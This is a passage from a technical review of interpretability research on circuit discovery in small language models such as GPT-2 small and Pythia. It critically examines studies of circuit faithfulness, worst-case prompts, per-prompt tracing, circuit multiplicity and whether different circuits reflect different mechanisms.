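Haklay and colleagues identify two errors that result. If an edge has a large positive effect at one token and a large negative effect at another, the two cancel and the edge looks unimportant. Small effects at many tokens can also add up, overstating an edge's importance so that it outranks one with a large effect at a single token. They ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task with and without each error and compared the top 1%. Cancellation changed 17.1% of that list and overstatement 17.5%, whereas rankings made by the same method from different subsets of the data differed by less than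 4%.

The position-aware method avoids both errors. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Position-aware circuits for this task had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. A smaller circuit is easier to interpret, but it also depends more on the layout of the discovery inputs. The IOI circuit also specifies positions, and it failed on DoubleIO prompts because a token that it had no connection for became relevant.

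### The worst prompts within the task

Prompts with an extra sentence lie outside the original task, so failures on them may not count against the circuit. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for failures within the task. It tested published circuits for IOI, greater-than, and a third task, completing the documentation of a Python function with the name of its next parameter. For each circuit, it measured how far the predictions differed from the model's on individual prompts, instead of averaging over all of them.

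Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ M(t) log(M(t) / C(t))

where M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when the two agree completely. If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of less than 1%.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran each circuit with resampling ablation. For each task, they paired every one of 1,000 ordinary prompts with every one of 1,000 corrupted prompts, and examined the pairs with the largest divergence among the resulting million. In the IOI circuit's original test with this kind of ablation, the corrupted prompt had the same place and object as the ordinary one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any combination in their main test and ran the matched version separately.

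| Task | Any pair: mean | Any pair: largest | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The worst IOI case was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit's most likely word was "them". Among the ten worst prompt pairs, the object was a kiss in four, a necklace in two and a basketball in four. When the researchers grouped all the pairs by object, the worst cases for kisses and necklaces had especially large divergences. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. They did not test this, and the basketball prompts don't fit it. Across the ten pairs, the correct name is usually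 a woman's and the names in the corrupted prompt are usually men's, so gender may also have contributed.

Much of the divergence in the main test may have little to do with choosing between two names. Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by the logit difference between the names, but KL divergence covers every word in the vocabulary. A circuit that outputs "them" could still give Tiffany a higher logit than Sean. The matched pairs are better evidence of a failure at the task itself. In all ten bad cases that the researchers list for these pairs, the circuit output the wrong one of the two names. In one, Brandon and Rachel have fun in a garden and Rachel gives someone a kiss. The model's output was "Brandon" and the circuit's was "Rachel". Eight of these ten prompts involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring.

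Such failures are rare. For matched pairs, half of the divergences were below 0.42 and 99% were below 2.49. The remaining 1% would barely affect an average over prompts. The prompts that produce them use the same templates as the others and draw on the same list of only eight objects.

The greater-than circuit was more robust. Even on its ten worst pairs in the main test, its most likely answer matched the model's. One could also have predicted that these pairs would do badly, because they combined a late year, such as 1694, which leaves few correct completions, with a corrupted prompt whose year ended in 01, which allows almost any. But the lower divergences are partly due to the task. Every number that is correct after 94 is also correct after 01, so a circuit that merely reproduced the answer to the corrupted prompt would still give the correct numbers some probability, whereas in IOI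 it would give the correct name almost none.

Random sampling can bound how common bad cases are, though it may miss the worst one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many samples this takes. With 1,049 independent pairs, for example, there is a 95% chance that the sixth-largest divergence in the sample is at least as large as the true 99th percentile. A researcher could then claim that the circuit stays within that divergence on at least 99% of pairs. The claim would cover only pairs drawn in the same way, and the circuit might do much worse on a ninth object.

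### A separate circuit for every prompt

If the model handles some prompts differently from others, a circuit for the whole dataset may mix several routes. Franco and colleagues avoid this by tracing each prompt separately, looking for the signals that cause an attention head to attend where it does.

Suppose a head at position d attends to position s. Before normalisation, its attention score is

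x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and the matrix Ω combines the head's query and key weights. A standard decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, u_k and v_k, each with a strength σ_k, so that the score becomes

Σ σ_k (x_dᵀ u_k)(v_kᵀ x_s)

Each term is large when x_d points along u_k and x_s points along the matching v_k. Since x_d is the sum of what all earlier components have written at that position, we can also work out how much each component contributes along each direction. The method uses this as follows:

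1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly.
2. List every combination of an earlier component and a direction. These are the candidate signals.
3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight.
4. Remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend.
5. Do the same for the heads that wrote those signals, and continue back through the model.

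The trace begins with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It requires only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, so the result does not depend on which information a corrupted prompt changes. On indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, the circuits for GPT-2 small averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges.

The researchers traced prompts in both name orders and 15 wordings, and grouped the circuits by the share of edges and directions they had in common. As described earlier, the circuits clustered by name order in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia-160m. Name mover 9.9 is important in both of GPT-2's clusters, but the signals it received at the last token pointed in partly opposite directions in the two clusters. In the BABA example, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", one signal marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. S-inhibition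 head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at "to", where 9.9 forms its query, and the match made 9.9 attend to "Kelly". In this prompt, directing the name mover to the second name has the same effect as turning it away from the subject.

A list of heads would not show this difference, nor would it show the differences the researchers found when they traced IOI in four languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model reused many components across languages, but the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, because some signals were specific to one language.

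The evidence for what the signals mean is weaker than the evidence that they differ. A description of a signal passed the researchers' test if a language model judged that it fit the contexts where the signal was strongest better than it fit random contexts. A smaller share of signals passed in Pythia-160m (50%) and in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google (31%), than in GPT-2 small. A description can also do better than chance without being accurate. Franco and colleagues also list as limits that they set the removal threshold by a rule of thumb and do not trace what causes an MLP block to write a signal. The removal test concerns a head's attention, not the model's answer, although ablating the signals in separate experiments often affected performance on IOI.

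### Testing circuits on variants of a task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, by Rai, Geva and Yao, tests whether an ordinary search would reveal that a dataset involves more than one mechanism. The researchers first mixed addition with a clearly different task, entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, keeping the top 5% of edges, and scored the circuits with the same faithfulness ratio as *MIB*, where 1 is a perfect match.

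| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found for each task doesn't work for the other, but the circuit found for a mixture of the two tasks works for both. This third circuit is mostly a combination of the first two, since 98% of its edges occur in at least one of them. A circuit's high score on a whole dataset therefore doesn't show that the model processes every prompt in the same way.

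Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the word order, the number of items or the vocabulary, and found a circuit for each variant. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they checked whether each circuit did about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

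Two of the IOI variants were ABBA and BABA prompts, so the results show what a researcher would find by searching on ABBA prompts alone. In the table, "estimated" means the method used gradients to estimate each edge's effect, and "measured" means it patched each edge. Qwen2.5-7B is an open model from Alibaba.

| Model and method | Circuit found on | Score on ABBA | Score on BABA |
|---|---|---|---|
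| GPT-2 small, estimated | ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small, estimated | BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, measured | ABBA | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 small, measured | BABA | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, estimated | ABBA | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, estimated | BABA | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In GPT-2 small, the ABBA circuit recovers little more than half of the model's performance on BABA prompts with either method. The BABA circuit does well on both orders compared with the ABBA circuit. This agrees with what Franco and colleagues found by a very different method. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two circuits are nearly interchangeable.

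When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one of the model's two mechanisms may include the other, or the two may overlap. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred. Four of these were IOI pairs, and three of those compared ordinary names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y", one pair in each model. The remaining three pairs involved entity binding with a list of eight boxes, where the model had to give the contents of the last box in one variant and an earlier box in the other.

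Some of the 86 one-way results may be due to chance. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall was larger than expected from a different sample of test prompts. But they kept the circuits fixed, so this margin does not include the variation from searching again on different discovery inputs. Circuits for two halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58, which suggests this variation is considerable. A failed transfer also doesn't establish that the model follows a different procedure, since the model may carry out the same steps through other edges.

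One proposed remedy is to group the prompts before searching for circuits. The method scores every edge on every prompt, keeps the edges that account for 99% of the total score on that prompt, and groups prompts with similar edges, without using task or variant labels. On a mixture of indirect object identification (IOI) and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 small, it formed seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task.

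The method was less successful within a single task. The researchers had to set the number of groups themselves, because the automatic choice split the data too finely. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the method separated the variants well, with all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity binding prompts falling into groups dominated by one variant. The circuits for these groups showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven cases and a weaker one in another, while random groups showed a division of labour in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ.

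### Stability and generalisation

If a model uses different circuits for different parts of a task, it may also perform unevenly across them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, examined this idea with addition in Gemma-2 2B. He divided the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Instead of choosing which edges belong to a circuit, he gave every edge a score for each subtask:

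c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

where L measures performance on a problem. He then compared subtasks by how similarly they ranked the model's 79,000 or so edges. The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A model is stable in his sense if the average correlation between two randomly chosen subtasks stays above a set value, whichever of the chosen ways of dividing up the task one uses.

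When Sun linked subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed roughly five families. Problems with the longer number first, such as 5842 + 17, and problems with the longer number second, such as 17 + 5842, fell into different families. Sun argues that if a model had learned that order doesn't matter in addition, it could swap the numbers and use the same circuit, so separate families should come with different accuracy. On 1,000 problems from each subtask, the model was more accurate when the longer number came first. In some cases, swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20%.

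Grouping the subtasks into families predicted a gap, but not which side would do better. The number of families also depends on the cut-off. At 0.4 there is only one, and close to 1 every subtask forms its own family. Sun describes the link with accuracy as a correlation that may be causal. The influence could run the other way, because an edge's score depends on the model's performance, and scores may be less reliable on subtasks where the model often fails. A model could also use different edges for the two orders and add correctly in both. Sun reports similar results for Boolean expressions and sports questions, so checking stability is a promising way to detect uneven performance, but stability doesn't establish that a model follows a single procedure.

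### Whether a circuit was ever meant to hold elsewhere

A defender of the original circuits could reply that nobody claimed they would work on other prompts. Nainani and colleagues themselves write that there is "no prior expectation" for a circuit to generalise, because researchers usually find and test it on one set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda limit the conclusions of patching to the prompts used. This reply is correct on the instance reading, and a failure on DoubleIO prompts does not contradict the score Wang and colleagues reported.

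But Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict the model's errors on prompts with an extra sentence. They also describe their three-step procedure in terms of names and repetitions, not fifteen templates. Similarly, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend their unmatched pairs by arguing that none of the roles given to the heads depends on the place or the object, so changing these should not matter if the explanation is right. The matched pairs don't need this argument, because their places and objects were the same as in the original kind of test.

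A defender of the circuit can still point out that faithfulness was always an average, and that the average for matched pairs is fairly good. That supports a claim about what usually happens on these templates, but it isn't enough for using a circuit in a safety-critical system, the use uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso have in mind, because an attacker or an optimisation process could search for the exceptions.

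Limiting the claim to certain kinds of prompts also makes it less informative. "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with this circuit" has to be narrowed to sentences about two people with ordinary first names that mention the recipient once before the model has to predict the name. Researchers can test the narrower claim on new prompts of the same kind, and widen it when the circuit passes the test on another kind.

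## Different circuits for the same task

Limiting a claim to one kind of prompt helps with the coverage question, but a different circuit might fit those prompts equally well. Two studies from 2026 found many circuits for a single task in the same language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Xi Chen and colleagues argue that a model has no single mechanism for a task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that the circuits differ but the computation stays the same. Jingcheng Niu worked on both studies.

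### Circuits that avoid each other

Chen and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 small and used a search that learns which edges to keep. Each edge e has an adjustable number l_e, which the function σ converts into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability of keeping the edge. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers and leaves the model's weights alone. Once the search has found a circuit R, the researchers run it again with a penalty for reusing R's edges. The new search minimises

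L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The fidelity term is low when the circuit does the task, and the completeness term is low when the rest of the model can't do it without the circuit. The other two terms are

L_sparsity = (1/|E|) × the sum of σ(l_e) over all edges in E

L_overlap = (1/|E|) × the sum of σ(l_e) over the edges in R

where E is the set of all the model's edges. The λs set the weight of each term. If λ_s and λ_o are equal, an edge from the old circuit costs twice as much as a new one.

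The researchers run a circuit by setting every edge outside it to zero. They call a subgraph that works this way a "sheaf", which is a circuit in the sense used here. Accuracy is the share of IOI prompts, half ABBA and half BABA, on which the circuit gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
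| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that occur in either, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmarks, most of them about grammar, two accurate circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

A and B share roughly twice the 46 or so edges that random selections of the same sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. In a separate series of penalised IOI searches, the first two circuits overlapped by 12.9%. Without the penalty, two searches with different random starting points found circuits that shared 292 edges, an overlap of 18.5%, compared with about 27 edges expected by chance. Circuits with almost no overlap exist, but ordinary searches return to many of the same edges, so the search has to be steered towards them.

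A and B also overlap more in their nodes than in their connections, so they differ mostly in how the nodes are connected. Each contains about 70% of the model's nodes, and the overlap between the two sets is 64%.

The researchers then ran the search 20 times, with and without the penalty.

| Search | Average edges per circuit | Average accuracy | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least one |
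|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 |
| With the penalty | 929 | 99.59% | 11 | 7,382 |

Chen and colleagues take the shrinking intersection as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core. But an intersection can only shrink as runs are added, since a single run that misses an edge removes it for good. Twenty random selections of 987 edges would almost certainly have no edge in common, and together they would cover about 15,000 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. The unpenalised searches covered fewer than half that many and still had 20 in common. They did not find a single circuit, but the circuits they found are concentrated in one part of the graph.

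Other search methods are unstable too. ACDC tests the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order. When the researchers changed only that order, ACDC returned IOI circuits that averaged 353 edges and had 174 in common. Edge attribution patching has no random element, but it returned different circuits when the researchers changed the names in the prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite Méloux and colleagues, who found that gradient-based scores of this kind vary widely across inputs.

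### Three edges and a head that suppresses names

Even if most of a circuit is replaceable, some small part of it might be indispensable. Chen and colleagues looked for such a part in the intersections of their IOI circuits. When they had reduced the intersection to 11 edges, it still had an accuracy of over 90%. An exhaustive search within those 11 found that three edges alone reach 86.7%:

1. from the input embedding to the first MLP block
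2. from that block to the values of head 10.7
3. from head 10.7 to the output

These edges seemed essential at first. Removing them from the other IOI circuits lowered the average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no circuit above 80% accuracy. The researchers then cut the edges in the otherwise intact model.

| Edges cut in the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
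| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They also found accurate circuits without any of the three edges when they searched on ABBA prompts alone or BABA prompts alone. They conclude that no edge is indispensable. The result from these separate searches is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit that always prefers the first name gets every ABBA prompt right. The search without the three edges may have found a circuit that solves only this easier problem.

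Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues identified. These heads attend like name movers but lower the logit of the name they attend to, so in the intact model head 10.7 makes the right answer less likely. It is the only attention head in the three-edge circuit, yet that circuit gives the right answer 86.7% of the time.

A likely explanation can be inferred from the two papers, but it needs testing. The circuit keeps the input to the head's values, but nothing reaches its queries or keys. The head then cannot distinguish between positions, so it should attend to all of them equally. Wang and colleagues had already calculated what the negative name movers write when they receive a name as it is represented just after the first MLP block, which is almost exactly the path that the three edges leave open. In 98% of cases, the name was among the five tokens whose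 logits the head lowered most. The subject occurs twice in an IOI prompt and the indirect object once. A head that attends equally to every token would therefore lower the subject's logit about twice as much, leaving the indirect object with the higher logit.

If this is right, the three-edge circuit suppresses the more frequent name. In the full model, the same head attends mostly to the indirect object. On the prompts with extra sentences about Mary, the three-edge circuit should favor neither name when Mary and John are mentioned equally often, and should favor John when Mary is mentioned more. The full model still favors Mary in both cases.

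It is unclear why accuracy collapses when a second edge is cut. The three edges form a chain, so cutting one breaks it, but this barely changes the model's accuracy. Losing the chain therefore can't explain the collapse. Cutting the second and third edges affects only head 10.7, whose direct effect is to reduce the correct name's lead, yet accuracy falls well below the 50% expected from guessing. The zeros may disturb later components in some other way, but the table alone does not show how.

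### Changing only how common the words are

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied word frequency, which should not affect the procedure a model uses, and looked at how much the circuits changed. In their main task, copying, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other random words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in the text that the Pythia models were trained on, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They ran ACDC on five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three independently generated datasets for each condition, which produced 75 circuits.

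Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within them. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models, but it never exceeded 0.032 and was comparable to the variation between repeated runs on a single band. A researcher with only one circuit per band would find that the two share about a third of their edges and might take this as evidence that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms, although circuits from the same band overlap almost as little.

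To test that conclusion, the researchers took the edges that occurred in the circuits for all five conditions as a core. They then added the edges specific to one condition, b, and measured how much the accuracy improved. Let Δ_b be the improvement on test prompts from b itself, and Δ_b→b′ the improvement on prompts from another condition b′. They define transfer efficiency as

TE(b) = (average of Δ_b→b′ over the other conditions) / Δ_b

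A value of 1 means the added edges help equally everywhere, and a value near 0 means they help only on their own band.

| Model | Share of circuit accuracy the core keeps | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 71.4% | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 66.9% | 0.304 | 0.282 | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410m | 53.3% | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96.4% |
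| Pythia-1b | 44.7% | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 13.7% | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97.0% |

The same number of random edges improved accuracy by at most 0.028. So edges that seemed specialised for rare words help almost as much with common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

The size of the gain on the circuit's own band weakens this result a little. In every model, that gain is as large as the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges may include some that a few other bands' circuits also contain. If they do, part of the transfer was to be expected.

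The largest model's circuits have a good deal in common, although the edges shared by all five conditions keep only 13.7% of the accuracy (first column of figures). Edges that occur in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to be in all five circuits is too strict, because the search may find a way around it in one condition. The 20-run intersections in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* are stricter still, because an edge that occurs in 19 of the 20 IOI circuits does not count towards their common core.

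Transfer in Pythia-1.4b differed by direction, which is not visible in the averages. Circuits from the two bands of rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. The difference did not reappear in a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", where the circuits for rarer words were no larger and transfer efficiency was at least 94%.

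The best evidence for a single computation comes from a test that doesn't depend on any circuit. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a run on one band into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band. The model's internal states for rare and common words are therefore interchangeable at that point, but this does not show that earlier layers produced them in the same way. The model settles on its answer in later layers when the words are rare, and the researchers could not identify why.

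### Could the test have found a difference?

Failing to find specialisation is weak evidence against it if the method would have missed it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known routes. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether a small transformer should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. Of the ten transformers they trained, seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but spared recall from the table, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

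The method gave a very different result on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, and circuits for different rules by 0.211. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This control shows that the method can detect a stark difference, the one between copying from the prompt and looking up an answer in a table. It doesn't show that the method would distinguish two procedures that use the same edges at different token positions, a difference that mattered for the IOI prompts with extra sentences. The researchers state this limit.

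They also report a small accuracy advantage, between 0.016 and 0.029, for a circuit's own band. It was statistically significant in all five models under resampling ablation but disappeared under zero ablation, and they regard it as a by-product of resampling. But zero ablation reduced the accuracy of the three largest models' circuits to almost nothing, so any advantage in those models would have been hard to detect.

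They also repeated the comparison with EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching. It selected largely different edges from ACDC, with an overlap between 0.28 and 0.60, and its circuits showed no consistent advantage on their own band. At the same size as the ACDC circuits, the EAP-IG circuits were much less accurate (2% compared with 88% in the largest model), so the comparison is more informative for EAP-IG circuits that are one and a half to five times as large, which recover at least half of the model's accuracy. The advantage of these larger circuits on their own band was still below five percentage points.

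The scoring method can hide these differences. In edge-level scoring, only the circuit's own edges carry their normal signals. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues used both methods to score the core shared by all conditions. Its accuracy was higher under source-level scoring, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A core that keeps 13.7% of the circuit's accuracy under edge-level scoring can therefore look nearly complete under source-level scoring. Source-level scoring also treats two circuits as identical if they have the same components but different connections.

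### From many circuits to no single mechanism

The argument in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* can be set out as follows:

1. Many circuits with little overlap can each perform the task alone.
2. If a circuit can perform the task alone, the intact model uses it as a mechanism for the task.
3. Circuits with little overlap are different mechanisms.
4. Therefore the intact model has many mechanisms for the task, and no single one.

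There is strong evidence that many circuits can perform the task if performing it means preferring one name to another. The evidence is weaker when the circuit has to reproduce more of what the model does. Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning repeatedly with two targets: a task-specific loss that scores the answer, and the KL divergence from the full model's predictions over the whole vocabulary.

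| Task | Target | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Answer only | 6.4% | 98.65% |
| IOI | Full distribution | 34.0% | 96.95% |
| Python documentation | Answer only | 10.9% | 99.75% |
| Python documentation | Full distribution | 34.4% | 88.25% |

They regard the higher overlap as an illusion of stability, caused by edges that preserve output unrelated to the task. That view is fair if the claim is only about choosing between two names. But someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small completes the sentence has good reason to prefer the stricter target, because the looser one allows circuits that match the model's output only on those two words. Even with the stricter target, the overlap is 34%, far below what a unique circuit would produce.

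Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that circuits with little overlap exist. It treats the model as approximately linear, so that a circuit's effect on the output is the sum of the effects of its edges. Suppose a circuit has s edges, each edge changes any output number by at most B, and we compare D output numbers. If we round every effect to the nearest multiple of δ, the number of possible results is at most

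(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The number of circuits with s edges can be much larger than this. If it is, two circuits must have nearly the same effect, just as two people in a group of 367 must share a birthday. If it is larger still, some such pair has little overlap.

D is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of outputs compared on each. Every additional output at least doubles the bound on possible results, while the number of circuits depends only on the model and is always below 2 to the power of its number of edges. The counting argument therefore gives no guarantee once D reaches the number of edges. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and each MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges. With one logit difference per prompt, the guarantee is lost by 156 prompts. With the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there is no guarantee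 even for a single prompt. Other circuits may still exist in these cases, but the counting argument doesn't prove it.

Another gap in the proof is that two circuits with the same effect could both disagree with the model. Their agreement with the model rests on a separate assumption that removing the other edges changes the logits very little, which is close to assuming that the circuits are faithful.

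### Does a circuit that works alone show what the intact model does?

The argument is weakest where it moves from "this circuit can do the task" to "the model uses this circuit", that is, from the instance reading to the default-route reading. Chen and colleagues write that their circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation", unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage.

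The paper's own figures give a reason to doubt that A and B are independent mechanisms operating side by side. If they were, the model should still be able to perform the task with B after losing A. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with some 30,000 others, but accuracy falls to 46.2%. So B succeeds when everything else is zero, but not inside the model that remains after A is removed. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, which would mean that A and B have a common core. Or perhaps the other edges interfere with B, which would make B's behaviour in isolation a poor guide to its behaviour within the model. Neither possibility fits two separate working mechanisms. The search objective also works against finding such mechanisms, since its completeness term favours circuits that the rest of the model can't do without.

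Zero ablation may also change what the remaining components compute. When a search sets over 96% of the edges to zero, these components receive inputs unlike any they received in training. Head 10.7 is probably an example. In the three-edge circuit, it appears to select the correct name by suppressing the repeated one, but in the intact model it suppresses the correct name.

The search could also construct a solution instead of finding one, because it uses gradient descent to choose any combination of 32,500 edges that fits the task. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues found that a large network with random weights contained a subnetwork that classified images as well as a smaller trained network. They only selected which connections to keep and trained none of the weights. Sutter and colleagues similarly found that a sufficiently flexible translation matched an algorithm to untrained Pythia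 models.

Running the penalised search on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights would be a useful control. If it found accurate IOI circuits there too, the accuracy of A and B would show little about what training had produced. If it found none, the circuits would at least depend on something the model had learned. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and the circuit always did better. That rules out the possibility that almost any subgraph would perform as well, but it doesn't test how much the search itself contributes.

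Bayat Makou and colleagues are more cautious about what their 75 circuits imply. They say circuits might vary because the search is unstable, because several subgraphs meet the same criteria, or because the model contains several independent pathways. They claim direct evidence only for the first two. They write that researchers would have to ablate several circuits in a targeted way to show that the model has independent pathways.

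They attribute the variation to the way ACDC removes edges, an explanation that doesn't require independent pathways. Removing an edge changes the measured importance of those that remain. When two edges can substitute for each other, whichever ACDC tests first may look dispensable, and the other then becomes necessary. A slight change in the prompts can reverse which edge is kept. As evidence, they ranked the edges by a different method. Most edges specific to one band fell near or beyond the cut-off for inclusion, while the edges shared by all bands ranked well inside it.

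### When two circuits carry out the same computation

Counting shared edges can't determine whether two circuits compute the same thing. In the copying results, circuits that shared about a third of their edges could replace one another, which counts against the remaining premise that circuits with little overlap are different mechanisms. High overlap doesn't establish that two circuits are the same mechanism either. The same name mover receives different signals in ABBA and BABA prompts, and head 10.7 seems to have one effect in the three-edge circuit and another in the full model.

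Sun and Toneva propose a definition that does not refer to edges. Two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their test, called congruity, applies this to two models without anyone having to write down either explanation:

1. Take a circuit for each model and make variants of the model by altering components outside the circuit. By assumption, this leaves the explanation intact.
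2. Measure how well a linear function can convert the internal states of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.

The score is 0 if a model's own variants are always closer, which means the two models are easy to tell apart. It is 1 if they are closer only half the time, which means the models can't be told apart.

They tried the test on transformers whose procedures they already knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same procedure had high scores. The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting procedures. The score thus reflects degrees of similarity, which is appropriate because whether two transformers use the same algorithm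 depends on how finely one describes the steps.

For IOI, the test separated GPT-2 models from Pythia models. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that Sun and Toneva cite. Merullo and colleagues found the same IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and Tigges and colleagues found a different one that recurs in Pythia models of every size. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues also tracked Pythia models through training and found that individual heads changed roles while the algorithm remained stable.

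Circuits for different tasks can also overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Merullo's team found about 78% overlap in attention heads between the GPT-2 medium circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects. They add that this study, like most such comparisons, counted heads and extracted only one circuit per task. Shared heads are evidence that the model reuses components, but finding out whether those components do the same thing in both tasks requires a transfer test or a comparison of the signals they carry.

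Applying congruity to A and B would not be straightforward. Sun and Toneva compare different models, although each circuit, run alone, could be treated as a model of its own. The greater obstacle is that anyone using the test has to know which components are irrelevant. Altering what lies outside A would damage most of B's connections. To judge whether the altered model still has the same explanation, we would need to know whether B is part of how the model works, which the test was supposed to help decide.

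### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as a valid realisation of the task. They think researchers should stop calling any of them "the" mechanism, but they do not think their results undermine circuit research. The pragmatic reply, discussed earlier for small Boolean networks, is the stronger claim that any explanation will do if it lets us predict and control the model.

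Under this reply, there need not be a single circuit, but the standard is still hard to meet. A and B both predict the answers to ordinary IOI prompts, but so could anyone who knows that GPT-2 small is good at the task. Predictions about new prompts and about interventions on the intact model are more useful, and a circuit that works alone may fail at both. The three-edge circuit scores 86.7%, yet cutting one of its edges has almost no effect on the model. If the circuit does work by suppressing the more frequent name, it would also give wrong predictions for prompts that mention Mary three times.

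The edges shared by most of the copying circuits do better on this standard. They were selected for agreement across conditions and recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. A researcher who knows them can predict that a circuit found on rare words will also work on common ones, whether or not other edges could perform the same task.

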